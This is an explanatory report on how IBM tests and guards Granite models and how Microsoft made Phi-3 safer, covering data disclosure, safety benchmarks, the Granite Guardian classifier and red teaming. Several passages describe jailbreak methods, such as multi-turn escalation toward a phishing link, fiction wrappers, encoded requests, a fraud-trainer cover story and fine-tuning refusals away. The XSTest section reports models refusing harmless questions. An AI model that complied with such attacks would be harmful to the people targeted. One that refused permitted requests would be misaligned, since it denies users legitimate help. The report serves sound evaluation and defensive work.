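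The form's sample answer to the same question includes cybersecurity risks and the design of bioweapons. IBM's list includes neither, but it still earned the point because the indicator requires only a complete list of the risks a company considered. "Harmful information" could include some questions about weapons or hacking, but this isn't clear from the label. IBM's policy on critical misuse of Granite does give foreign-backed cyberattacks as an example, but it deals with incidents after release.

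IBM also disclosed that it will delay a model's release unless the model averages at least 0.8 out of 1 on AttaQ, IBM's own set of hostile prompts. The average covers the same seven categories, so the threshold includes no separate limit for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

IBM did well here compared with the rest of the industry. Wan and colleagues found that, of the 13 companies, only four both tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM let outsiders reproduce its risk tests. IBM also named two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, that it pays to red-team some Granite models before release. The firms give their results to IBM, but the public does not see them.

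IBM's point for showing that its mitigations work is more doubtful. Wan and colleagues list IBM among three companies that disclosed evaluations of their mitigations. But IBM said it doesn't measure risk before safety training, because at that stage the model can't follow instructions well enough for the usual tests. The scorers accepted this explanation, although it gives no evidence of how much the training helped.

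### How Phi compares

Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 index, and the researchers didn't score it. Wan and colleagues report several companies' reasons for declining without naming the companies. One company argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers. That is a weak excuse, since the three highest scorers all focus on enterprise customers.

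Microsoft had taken part in the previous edition. Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft* (2024) shows that Phi-2 earned four of the ten points for disclosure about training data. Microsoft gave the amount of data and named its main web sources, Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama. It said the web data came with licence files on Hugging Face, but the scorers couldn't find the licence information and awarded no points for copyright or licensing.

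Microsoft appears to have disclosed less about Phi-4's sources than about Phi-2's. The European Open Source AI Index's *Phi* page, dated April 2026, reports that Microsoft released no datasets for Phi-4 or Phi-4-reasoning and disclosed nothing about the data for main training or post-training beyond "very generic claims about filtering for high quality". It also found no training code from Microsoft, whereas IBM has released a version of its training code. Microsoft's limited data summary follows the EU AI Act's template.

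Both companies release their models' weights, but IBM gives customers who need to know what went into a model much more information about the training data. Microsoft may have commercial reasons for disclosing less, since a detailed list of Phi's carefully chosen training material would help competitors copy it. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage AI companies in general from discussing their data.

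### Copyright, provenance and audit records

IBM's disclosures are most useful to a company's lawyers and procurement staff. If a software company worries that Granite might reproduce code with a restrictive licence, IBM can point to the filter that removes repositories with such licences and to the code datasets it has named. The filter reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because people sometimes upload code under a licence they had no right to grant.

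The records should also help with specific complaints. If a publisher claims that IBM trained on its articles, IBM should be able to search its store to find which documents it used. Customers can't run that search, but they can ask IBM to do it or request a contract that requires it. A Phi customer would have to rely on Microsoft's internal records, and the European index found no public detail about them.

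IBM offers some customers an indemnity for copyright claims, a promise to cover certain losses if another party sues them. According to Stanford CRFM, the indemnity covers certain intellectual property claims, has no cap, and applies when customers use Granite through watsonx. It doesn't apply to open-source use, so an insurer running Granite through watsonx could have IBM's protection while another running the same model from a free download would not. A customer that plans to fine-tune the model should check whether the contract covers the altered version.

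## How IBM tests Granite for harmful output

A business can't predict from the sources of Granite's training data how the model will respond to a request for a racist joke or a phishing email. To control those responses, IBM decides which harms to avoid, trains Granite on suitable examples and tests the result. It also offers a guardrail model, Granite Guardian, which customers can run alongside Granite.

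### The harms IBM looks for

IBM says it aligns Granite "according to a safety policy and risk taxonomy" (a sorted list of risks). The web page where IBM says this includes neither document, but three other lists give a fair idea of what IBM looks for: the seven risks it reported to Stanford; the criteria built into Guardian 4.1, shown on the model's Ollama download page; and the much longer AI Risk Atlas, IBM's public catalogue of AI risks.

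| List | IBM's use for it | Harms named |
|---|---|---|
| Seven risks reported to Stanford | Developing Granite and approving releases | Explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse, leaks of personal information |
| Guardian 4.1's criteria | Checking a system while it runs | Social bias, jailbreaks, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, general harm, faults in retrieval and tool calls |
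| AI Risk Atlas | Helping businesses identify risks | Dozens, including privacy, bias, disinformation and "dangerous use" |

IBM's 80 or so policies on sensitive questions are more specific than any of these lists. IBM staff drafted the policies with the company's data governance experts. IBM Research doesn't list their topics, so some may deal with weapons or hacking.

### Safety training

IBM turns each policy into training examples with DiGiT, its software for generating synthetic data. For a policy on household chemicals, the model might explain in one example which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and in another refuse to help someone poison a neighbour's dog.

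A team under the IBM researcher Nathalie Baracaldo also runs Granite through recent safety benchmarks, looks for weak spots and generates more examples to fix them. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a model can get better at the kinds of question in a benchmark without becoming equally safe elsewhere. Scores on tests that IBM never used to guide training would be better evidence, but IBM Research doesn't name the benchmarks that Baracaldo's team used, so readers can't tell which scores those are.

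Synthetic examples also tend to resemble one another. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says people have to supply the more diverse ones, which may be why IBM hired DataForce to collect extra safety data.

IBM's published account of safety training differs between Granite versions. *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes fine-tuning on about 4.1 million examples, followed by four stages of reinforcement learning. The stages cover, in order, a mixture of tasks such as science and database queries, general chat, the model's knowledge of its own identity and limits, and mathematics. None of the stages is specifically for safety. A judge model also scored the fine-tuning examples on six qualities, including correctness and conciseness but not harmfulness. The 4.1 million examples probably included some on safety, though IBM doesn't say how many.

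Granite 4.2 has a clearer record. Kili Technology's *Data Story*, which compiles figures from IBM's documents, reports that about 58,000 of the roughly 7.2 million fine-tuning examples (0.8%) cover safety. That could be enough to teach a model to refuse common harmful requests, and the effect would show up in test results. The last stage of reinforcement learning also rewards the model for resisting jailbreaks and refusing when appropriate.

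IBM also plans to use technology from the company Hirundo for machine unlearning, which changes a finished model to make unwanted outputs less likely without retraining it from scratch. At the launch of Granite 4.2, IBM Research wrote that the technology "is going to be used", although Kili Technology describes it as already applied. Model files downloaded in August 2026 may therefore not include this change.

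### Scores for Granite 4.0 and 4.1

IBM has published results from three safety benchmarks for these versions. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks. The 4.0 scores come from *granite-4.0-h-small*, IBM's model card for the largest 4.0 model.

| Model | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ | Tulu 3 safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | 97.06 | 86.05 | Not given |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro (3B) | 96.28 | 84.44 | Not given |
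| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (7B) | 97.77 | 86.61 | Not given |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (32B) | 97.30 | 86.64 | Not given |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 93.95 | 81.88 | 66.84 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.80 | 81.19 | 75.57 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 96.41 | 85.76 | 78.19 |

SALAD-Bench, which outside researchers released in 2024, has about 21,000 questions in 66 categories of harm. A judge model marks each response safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage marked safe. The benchmark also has smaller sets of questions with jailbreaks added. IBM doesn't specify which questions it used.

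AttaQ, IBM's own benchmark, has about 1,400 hostile questions. In the original study, a separate model rated how harmless each response was, and the researchers averaged the ratings. If IBM still scores the test this way, an AttaQ score of 86 is an average harmlessness rating, not the percentage of responses that were safe.

The Tulu 3 suite, from the Allen Institute for AI, averages the scores from six tests. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful and others use jailbreaks. The suite also includes harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and a model loses points for refusing them. Granite 4.1 scored much lower on this suite than on the other two benchmarks. The average doesn't show whether the model produced harmful answers to jailbreaks or refused too many harmless requests, which are different problems for a customer.

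Granite 4.1 mostly did worse than 4.0 on the safety tests used for both versions. The conventional 3B model's SALAD-Bench score fell from 97.06 to 93.95, so its rate of unsafe responses roughly doubled, from about 3 in 100 to 6 in 100. IBM promotes the 4.1 8B model as matching or beating the larger 4.0 H Small, and supports the claim with a chart of benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. The chart includes no safety tests. The 8B model scored 1.5 points lower than H Small on SALAD-Bench and almost 5.5 points lower on AttaQ, another safety test.

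IBM's release threshold of 0.8 on AttaQ equals 80 in the table. If that threshold still applied to Granite 4.1, the 8B model passed by just over one point.

On 7 October 2025, five days after releasing Granite 4.0, IBM added a default system prompt, which the software places before the user's message. The prompt is an instruction to keep responses "professional, accurate, and safe". IBM doesn't state whether it measured the scores with this prompt in place, which complicates the comparison. Any user can replace the prompt, so a score that depends on it might not hold for a customer's own chatbot.

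IBM claims that Granite beats similar models on core safety benchmarks, but neither the 4.0 card nor the 4.1 article includes competitors' scores on these three tests. The longer evaluation of 4.0, linked from the project's code page, *granite 4.0 language models*, may contain more. For 4.1, a buyer would have to run the same tests on a competitor's model to check the claim.

### No safety scores on the Granite 4.2 card

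IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026) has a table of 20 benchmarks for the current models, and none of the benchmarks measures safety. Kili Technology's list of results from IBM's technical post on 4.2 doesn't include a safety score either.

IBM made the same change to its main Granite web page. The version for 4.1, IBM's *Granite*, included AttaQ in a short table of benchmarks. For 4.2, IBM replaced that table with one that has no safety test. The page does give the number of IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, 1102257-1.

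The 4.2 card gives a warning instead of a score: "While aligned for safety, the model may occasionally produce inaccurate, biased, or unsafe responses." "Occasionally" could mean one response in a hundred or one in ten thousand. IBM adds that the model's written reasoning "may contain unpolished or intermediate thoughts". This could matter for safety because a model might work through a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. A business that stores the reasoning or shows it to customers would need to check it too.

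The scores for 4.1 are a poor substitute for scores for Granite 4.2, which could be safer or less safe. Granite 4.2 starts from the 4.1 base models, but IBM gave it new fine-tuning, much more reinforcement learning and a separate reward for safety. IBM may well have run AttaQ on 4.2 privately, since its release rule depends on that test, and publishing the result would take almost no effort.

### Red teaming and the bug bounty

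IBM also red-teams the Granite language models, because benchmarks mostly use fixed questions and a real attacker can keep trying. It uses ARES, an open-source framework from IBM Research. A tester gives ARES a set of harmful goals, a strategy for getting the model to comply and a way to judge the responses, and ARES then runs the attacks automatically.

IBM uses ARES to run both single-shot and adaptive multi-turn attacks. In a single-shot attack, ARES sends one prompt, perhaps a request for a phishing email inside a long piece of fiction. In a multi-turn attack, it adjusts each message to the model's last response. It might first ask how banks word their security alerts, then request a sample alert, and then a version with a link to a fake login page. A model that would refuse the last request if it were sent alone may comply when it follows a few harmless ones.

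IBM's description of this work includes no results. A success rate would be useful only if IBM also stated how many attempts and turns ARES had for each goal, because an attack that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth try. One advantage of IBM releasing ARES is that customers can run it themselves, but most will probably lack the staff to do it well.

IBM also uses other companies' red-teaming tools. Its bug bounty with HackerOne lets people outside IBM and its paid security firms test Granite. Soule and Bergmann announced the partnership as recent when they launched Granite 4.0. A bounty can find attacks that IBM's staff never thought of, and IBM can use each one to create new training examples. A bounty can't produce a defect rate, because the number of reports depends on how many people take part and how much they can earn. A published report could also help attackers, who can keep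 using the faulty version.

### How Granite Guardian works

Guardian is a language model that IBM trained to judge text rather than hold a conversation. The customer's software sends it some text and a criterion, such as "the user's message attempts a jailbreak". Guardian outputs "yes" if the text meets the criterion and "no" if it doesn't. Mozilla.ai explains in its developer documentation, *GraniteGuardian*, that criteria normally describe a violation, so "yes" means that something is wrong.

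The text can be a user's prompt, a model's response or both. Guardian works with models from any developer. It can also check two kinds of fault that matter to businesses:

- In a system that uses retrieval, the software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Guardian can check whether the documents are relevant, whether the response is faithful to them and whether it answers the question.
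- When a model calls other software, Guardian can compare the call with a list of available tools. It should notice if a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or makes up an account number.

Customers can also write their own criteria, for instance to forbid investment advice. Guardian 4.1 can write out its reasoning before it answers, which helps a person review the decision but takes longer. IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* recommends skipping the reasoning when speed matters. For customers who need a faster or cheaper model, IBM offers Granite-Guardian-HAP-38M, which has only 38 million parameters.

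IBM built the first Guardian models by further training Granite 3.0. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that the training data combined labels from a diverse group of people with synthetic examples of jailbreaks and retrieval faults. For version 4.1, IBM describes a similar mix of human labels and synthetic data from its internal red teaming.

### An example of Guardian at work

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs a customer chatbot on Granite and uses Guardian to check both the customers' messages and the chatbot's replies. The probabilities in this example are invented.

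1. A user claims to be training the bank's fraud team and asks for a realistic text message that would trick customers into revealing their passwords.
2. The bank's software sends the message to Guardian with the jailbreak criterion. Guardian gives a 30% probability of "yes". The bank blocks anything at 50% or above, so the message goes through to Granite.
3. Granite accepts the cover story and writes the text message.
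4. Before showing it to the user, the software sends the request and the response to Guardian with the criterion for general harm. Guardian now gives a probability of 92%.
5. The software discards the response and shows a standard refusal. It also records the exchange for a member of staff to review.

The second check worked better because the harm was obvious in the response, whereas an honest trainer could have written the request. Guardian itself didn't block anything, so the user would have received the text message if the bank's programmers had only logged the result.

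The same chatbot might tell another customer that closing an account is free when the bank's price list shows a $25 fee. Checks for harm would not flag this response, but a check against the price list should. For most banks, mistakes like this are probably much more common than requests for phishing messages.

### Choosing a threshold

The bank chose its 50% threshold, and *Granite Guardian* allows customers to set their own. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the bank tests Guardian on 1,000 messages, of which people have labelled 50 as harmful. It might get results like these, which are also invented:

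| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 19 |
| 20% | 47 | 3 | 95 |

Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 20% catches seven more harmful messages but blocks 76 more harmless ones. A children's education service might accept that, but the bank might prefer 50%, because at 20% it would turn away one in ten honest customers.

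Harmful messages are usually much rarer in real traffic than in this test set. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the 20% threshold would block about 100 harmless messages for every harmful one it caught. A business should therefore test thresholds on its own customers' messages.

IBM trained and tested the first Guardian models on English, while Granite supports 12 languages. A threshold that works well for English messages may miss more harm in Czech or Korean.

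### Guardian's results

IBM reports an F1 score of 0.79 for Guardian 4.1 on safety. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model would score 0.79 if both shares were 79%, but other combinations give the same score, so a customer can't tell from F1 alone what share of harmful texts Guardian would miss.

IBM reports that Guardian detects faulty tool calls with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 to 0.79. This is the average of the share of faulty calls it catches and the share of sound calls it passes, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Guardian could reach 0.75 by missing a quarter of the faulty calls and flagging a quarter of the sound ones. That seems too unreliable for approving bank transfers without human review, though it could still help staff decide which calls to review. IBM also reports a score of 0.76 for detecting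 responses that are unfaithful to their source documents.

The comparison on IBM's Granite 4.1 page doesn't show that Guardian detects abuse better than other guardrails. IBM states there that Guardian "outperforms similar models on standard benchmarks" and gives jailbreaks, profanity and invented facts as examples, but the table below that claim covers mathematics, coding and instruction following. The table appears to measure how well Guardian picks the best of several answers. Guardian scores 70.29 overall, against 81.54 for a perfect judge.

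GuardBench is a more relevant benchmark, built by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre from 40 existing safety datasets. It has a public leaderboard for guardrail models. IBM claims that Guardian models hold six of the top ten places, but doesn't date the ranking or state which places they hold. The claim appears on the same page as an introduction to Guardian 4.1, which came out in April 2026. The six places probably include several older versions and sizes, so the ranking is weak evidence of how 4.1 performs. Developers keep releasing new guardrails, so customers should check the current leaderboard before relying on the claim.

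### Running Granite without Guardian

The Granite language models work without Guardian. In the 4.2 card, IBM recommends using the two together, but the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require it, and somebody who downloads only Granite gets none of Guardian's protection.

Many honest users have reasons to leave Guardian out. Guardian 4.1 has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it would add about 16 gigabytes of memory to the 6 used by the 3B Granite model it might be checking. Each check also delays the response. IBM has made checking less demanding for some users with its *Granite Guardian Library*, which includes a small add-on that lets Granite 4.0 Micro do Guardian's job. Developers still have to install the add-on and write software that acts on its output.

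Guardian can also fail when it is running. IBM warns that hostile inputs may cause it to give unsafe outputs, and that it works as intended only with the prescribed yes-or-no format. An attacker with a private copy of Granite doesn't have to get past Guardian, but one who uses the bank's chatbot must get past both models. An attacker who can send the chatbot unlimited messages might eventually find one that does, but this takes more work than defeating Granite alone, so the bank still benefits from running both.

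### Chemical, biological and cyber misuse

IBM didn't name chemical weapons, biological weapons or cyberattacks in the seven Granite risks it reported to Stanford or in Guardian's built-in criteria, though Guardian's "general harm" criterion is broad enough to include some requests of this kind. IBM's general guidance, the AI Risk Atlas, does have an entry on "dangerous use", which covers people who use a model purely to harm others. The entry's example is a news report about language models helping to plan a biological attack.

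IBM has almost certainly tested Granite with questions about weapons and hacking. SALAD-Bench includes such questions, and HarmBench, one of the six tests in the Tulu 3 suite, has categories for cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons. But IBM publishes only overall scores, which don't show how Granite handles each subject. If 4% of a benchmark's questions were about weapons, a model could answer all of them, refuse every other harmful request and still score 96 out of 100.

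Scores for each category would fix this, and IBM must already have the responses it needs to calculate them for Granite 4.1. These scores would show how often Granite refuses to help with weapons or hacking, but would not measure its capabilities.

A business that wants to block these requests now can write its own criterion for Guardian. IBM warns that custom criteria need testing. To test this one, the business would need realistic weapons questions and someone qualified to judge the answers.

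## The cycle of testing and retraining used for Phi-3

IBM uses red-team findings to improve Granite but publishes almost nothing about them. Microsoft has been more open about Phi. Its *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how staff put three models through repeated rounds of testing and retraining, and is still the fullest public account of how the company tries to make a Phi model safe. The scores are out of date, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 and the rival models in the comparison are as old as Phi-3.

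### The five stages

Microsoft calls the method a "break-fix" cycle, in which one team tries to break the model, another repairs it with more training, and the process repeats. Each round has five stages.

1. Staff assemble safety data. They began with public datasets and improved them, for example by having GPT-4 write new responses. They then added their own examples to deal with faults that the red team had reported.
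2. They train the model on these data, mixed with ordinary examples. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), unwanted outputs served as the rejected half of these pairs.
3. They run safety and quality tests on several versions of the model, each trained on a different mixture of data, and pick the best candidates.
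4. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the candidates.
5. Staff combine the test scores with the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should fix.

For example, a model might refuse to insult a nationality but comply when the user asks for the insults as a stand-up routine. The red team would report this, and the training staff would write examples of the model refusing the disguised request. They would also want examples of harmless comedy, or the model might learn to refuse all jokes. The red team would then test the next version and might find that the same trick works with song lyrics.

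Microsoft doesn't give the number of rounds. The red team's feedback on the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, shaped the training data, and Microsoft reports using the same datasets for the two larger models, with slightly more samples. The three models still behaved quite differently in the tests below, so a safety score for one size doesn't reliably predict the score for another.

### The red team and its tools

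The AI Red Team dates from 2018 and serves the whole company. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team only finds risks, which the product teams then fix. For Phi-3, the red team worked independently of the staff who did the safety training.

This separation is valuable because people who train a model tend to test for the faults they already had in mind. The red team chose its harm categories from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules, and those categories didn't necessarily match the ones in the training data. But the testers and developers all work for Microsoft, and members of both teams co-wrote the paper. Microsoft doesn't say that the red team can block a release.

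The categories were current events, phishing and cybersecurity, fairness and bias, hate speech, sexual content, and violence. They did not include chemical or biological weapons. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that small models may not need testing for knowledge of such weapons because that knowledge is probably only rudimentary.

The red team automated much of its work with PyRIT, its own toolkit, which Microsoft released under the MIT licence. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) explain that a dataset supplies a harmful request, which a converter can disguise, for example by translating it or putting it into Morse code. PyRIT sends the result to the model, scores the response and stores the exchange. It can also have a second model run the conversation and adapt to each response. In a demonstration, a bot running on GPT-4o got Gandalf, a chatbot built as a hacking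 game, to reveal its password on the first four of ten levels.

Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a model can detect hate speech or explicit sexual content in text, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only experts can judge accurately. For Phi-3, the red team checked PyRIT's automated scores by hand and corrected them where necessary.

### Four kinds of attack

The red team imagined two types of attacker and gave each of them two ways to attack.

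| Attacker | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly for harmful content in English | Keeps asking over several turns, with GPT-4 playing the attacker |
| Intermediate | Disguises the same requests with simple codes or adds well-known jailbreaks | Gets the model to agree to a series of requests first, or starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates |

The Phi-3 testing covers low-skilled and intermediate attackers, but not advanced ones. The low-skilled attacker is a typical chatbot user who asks directly for harmful content. The intermediate attacker tries to get around the safety training, using only methods that anybody could find online.

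Microsoft chose these scenarios to reflect the most common ways users might get harmful content. This fits the red team's general experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple techniques, because these often work as well as sophisticated ones and cost less.

That is a good reason to test simple attacks first, but a weaker reason to test only those when the model is open-weight. Some stronger attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which prompt will defeat it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that these attacks usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow, but everyone who downloads Phi-3 has it. PyRIT includes an attack of this type, but none of the four scenarios uses it.

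More importantly, no scenario includes an attacker who can retrain the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that security work should aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. The break-fix cycle probably made Phi-3 harder to attack with prompts. But an attacker will take the easiest route available, and Microsoft didn't measure how much data or computing it would take to train the refusals away. Once one person has done it, they can share the altered copy, and nobody else has to repeat the work.

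The red team ran the same tests on Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 to compare Phi-3 with other open models. Microsoft doesn't report those results, so its published comparisons all come from benchmarks.

### Scores from simulated conversations

Microsoft's own benchmark is the most informative of these. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind it. Experts on a type of harm write conversation templates and rules for judging the responses. GPT-4 then plays the user in conversations with the model under test and applies the rules to its responses.

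Microsoft tested Phi-3 with five kinds of conversation. In the first, the model has to answer from a given text, and the judge rates its "ungroundedness" from 0 (fully supported by the text) to 4 (not supported at all). In the other four, the user asks for a third party's protected material, asks the model to continue harmful text, asks it to summarise harmful text, or tries a jailbreak. The judge rates these responses for severity from 0 (no harm) to 7 (extreme harm).

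Microsoft turns the severity ratings into defect rates. DR-x is the share of responses with a severity of x or higher. If ten responses have severities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7, seven score at least 1 and three score at least 3, so DR-1 is 70% and DR-3 is 30%.

Lower figures are better throughout this table.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
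|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungroundedness (0–4) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Third-party material (DR-1) | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continuing harmful text (DR-3) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarising harmful text (DR-3) | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Jailbreak (DR-1) | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

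Microsoft describes the Phi-3 scores as better than or comparable to the others in all five tests. That is mostly fair, but Phi-3-medium's defect rate for summaries was over a third higher than Llama 3's. Phi-3 also did no better than Phi-2 on third-party material, with a defect in one conversation out of four, which would matter to a business worried about copyright.

The jailbreak row counts every response with a severity of 1 or more, while the row for requests to continue harmful text leaves out severities 1 and 2. Microsoft doesn't publish how many responses to those requests had a severity of 1 or 2, so the table doesn't show that jailbreaks caused ten times as many problems.

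The judge is another source of uncertainty. Magooda and colleagues compared GPT-4's and people's ratings of the groundedness of 266 answers on a five-point scale. The ratings were identical 60% of the time and within one point of each other 80.5% of the time. GPT-4 sometimes rated the same response differently when asked again. Magooda and colleagues warn that the defect rates are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often harm occurs in the real world, and that a rate of zero only means that the model passed that particular set of tests.

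They also recommend treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound. This is sensible, although they acknowledge that the judge can also label harmless content as harmful. A further problem, specific to Phi-3, is that GPT-4 wrote some of the safety training data, played the user and marked the responses, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. Microsoft reports no check for this.

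Microsoft has published different results on this benchmark for Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model. Its defect rate for third-party material is 10.5% in the Phi-3 technical report and 15.2% in the break-fix paper. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, which may come from separate test runs or slightly different versions of the model. Whatever the cause, gaps of a percentage point or two between models in the table probably mean very little.

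### Answering and refusing

A model can get a low defect rate by refusing almost everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a public test that detects this. It has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to gut a fish or where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions made by slightly changing the safe ones. A good model answers the safe questions and refuses the unsafe ones.

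Microsoft reports the results as refusal rates, which convert to these counts:

| Model | Unsafe prompts answered (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 7 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 42 | 31 |
| Phi-2 | 197 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 192 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 9 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 6 |

Phi-3-medium answered 42 unsafe prompts and Llama 3 answered 37, a small difference. The gap was much larger on safe prompts, of which Phi-3-medium refused 31 and Llama 3 refused 6. Microsoft writes that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which probably understates the difference for users with harmless questions.

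Microsoft says that all the models trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. Its explanation mistakenly equates helpfulness with a higher refusal rate for safe prompts, but a model that refuses more of these prompts is less helpful. Microsoft's table correctly labels lower rates as better, so the mistake doesn't affect the results.

Models that refuse more unsafe prompts tend to refuse more safe ones too, but not always. Phi-3-small refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, but it also refused more safe ones than any other model. Phi-3-medium did better than Phi-3-mini on both measures, and Llama 3 did better than either of them. A model can learn to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it doesn't have to become less useful as it becomes safer.

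The counts also depend on what testers treat as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues read an early Llama 2 model's responses themselves and counted full refusals for 99.5% of the unsafe prompts, but GPT-4 classified only 85% of the same responses as full refusals. Microsoft doesn't state how it classified the XSTest responses. If it used one method for every model, the ranking should be fairly reliable, but the five-prompt gap between Phi-3-medium and Llama 3 is too small to mean much.

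XSTest can't establish that a model is safe in general. Its prompts are short English questions with no follow-up, and Röttger and colleagues say the unsafe ones aren't a comprehensive safety test. They included these prompts mainly to catch models that answer everything, as Phi-2 nearly did.

### Recognising harm and producing it

Microsoft also used two public benchmarks that mostly measure whether a model can recognise harmful text, rather than what the model writes.

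*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into eight areas, and Microsoft used seven of them. Three of the seven measure robustness, meaning whether the model still answers correctly when someone alters the wording, changes the style (to Shakespearean English, for instance) or puts misleading examples in the prompt. The other four are stereotypes, privacy, ethics and fairness. For fairness, the tester changes only a detail such as a person's gender and checks whether the answer stays the same.

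For the eighth area, toxicity, Microsoft substituted *ToxiGen*. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built this dataset by using a language model to generate more than 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. Many of the toxic statements contain no slurs or swearing. The dataset is meant to test programs that detect hate speech, and a high score for Phi-3 means that it can tell toxic statements from harmless ones.

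Higher scores are better in this table, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Robustness to altered wording | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.516 | 0.381 | 0.497 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar input | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.719 | 0.575 | 0.572 |
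| Privacy | 0.926 | 0.993 | 0.824 | 0.688 | 0.905 |
| Ethics | 0.754 | 0.775 | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.766 |
| Fairness | 0.825 | 0.589 | 0.663 | 0.827 | 0.950 |
| ToxiGen | 0.764 | 0.827 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.572 |

No model scored best on every benchmark. Phi-3's weakest results are for fairness, where the two larger models scored below the older Phi-2 (0.668) and far below Gemma. This was a reason for concern for any lender considering Phi-3 to help sort applications. Llama 3, which scored very well on XSTest, is missing from both of these benchmarks.

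Microsoft tells readers to treat the DecodingTrust scores as measures of performance on language tasks such as detecting harmful content, rather than of what the model generates. Privacy is a partial exception, because that test checks for personal information in the model's responses.

A model can recognise a racist joke and still write one on request. In the original DecodingTrust study, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. Some prompts raised the probability of toxic output to almost 100% for both models.

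Microsoft left out the toxicity tests that measure how toxic a model's own writing is. It preferred ToxiGen because that test has more prompts, but ToxiGen measures something else. The simulated conversations and red teaming partly fill this gap, since both examine what Phi-3 writes.

### The 75% reduction

Microsoft's main evidence that the cycle as a whole works is that the models produced 75% less harmful content, on average, after several rounds of it. This figure should be treated with the same caution as Granite's benchmark scores, because Microsoft may have used the tests to guide training. The prompts came from the red team, whose findings Microsoft had used to create training data, so the models may have been trained on the same prompts or very similar ones. Microsoft doesn't say whether it reserved any prompts only for testing.

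Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 40 of the red team's 100 prompts before the cycle and 10 afterwards, a 75% fall. On 100 new prompts of equal difficulty, the number of harmful responses might fall from 40 to 20, or only 50%.

Unlike IBM, Microsoft breaks its result down by type of harm in a chart. It warns that the chart's percentages are higher than they would be in normal use because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful responses.

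Microsoft also claims that repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically could. This is plausible, since each round reveals faults that the last one missed or created. But Microsoft compares the models only before safety training and after several rounds. To support the claim, it would also have to show the results after the first round.

Phi-3.5-Vision, which takes images as well as text, provides better evidence that safety training works. Microsoft tested it with and without safety training on two public benchmarks, scored out of 10. The training raised its score from 3.56 to 5.44 on RTVLM and from 4.66 to 9.10 on VLGuard. People outside Microsoft wrote these benchmarks, although Microsoft designed some of its training data around the harm categories in public benchmarks. The model still sometimes solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep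 out bots, and described scam images without objecting.

### Phi-3.5 in other languages

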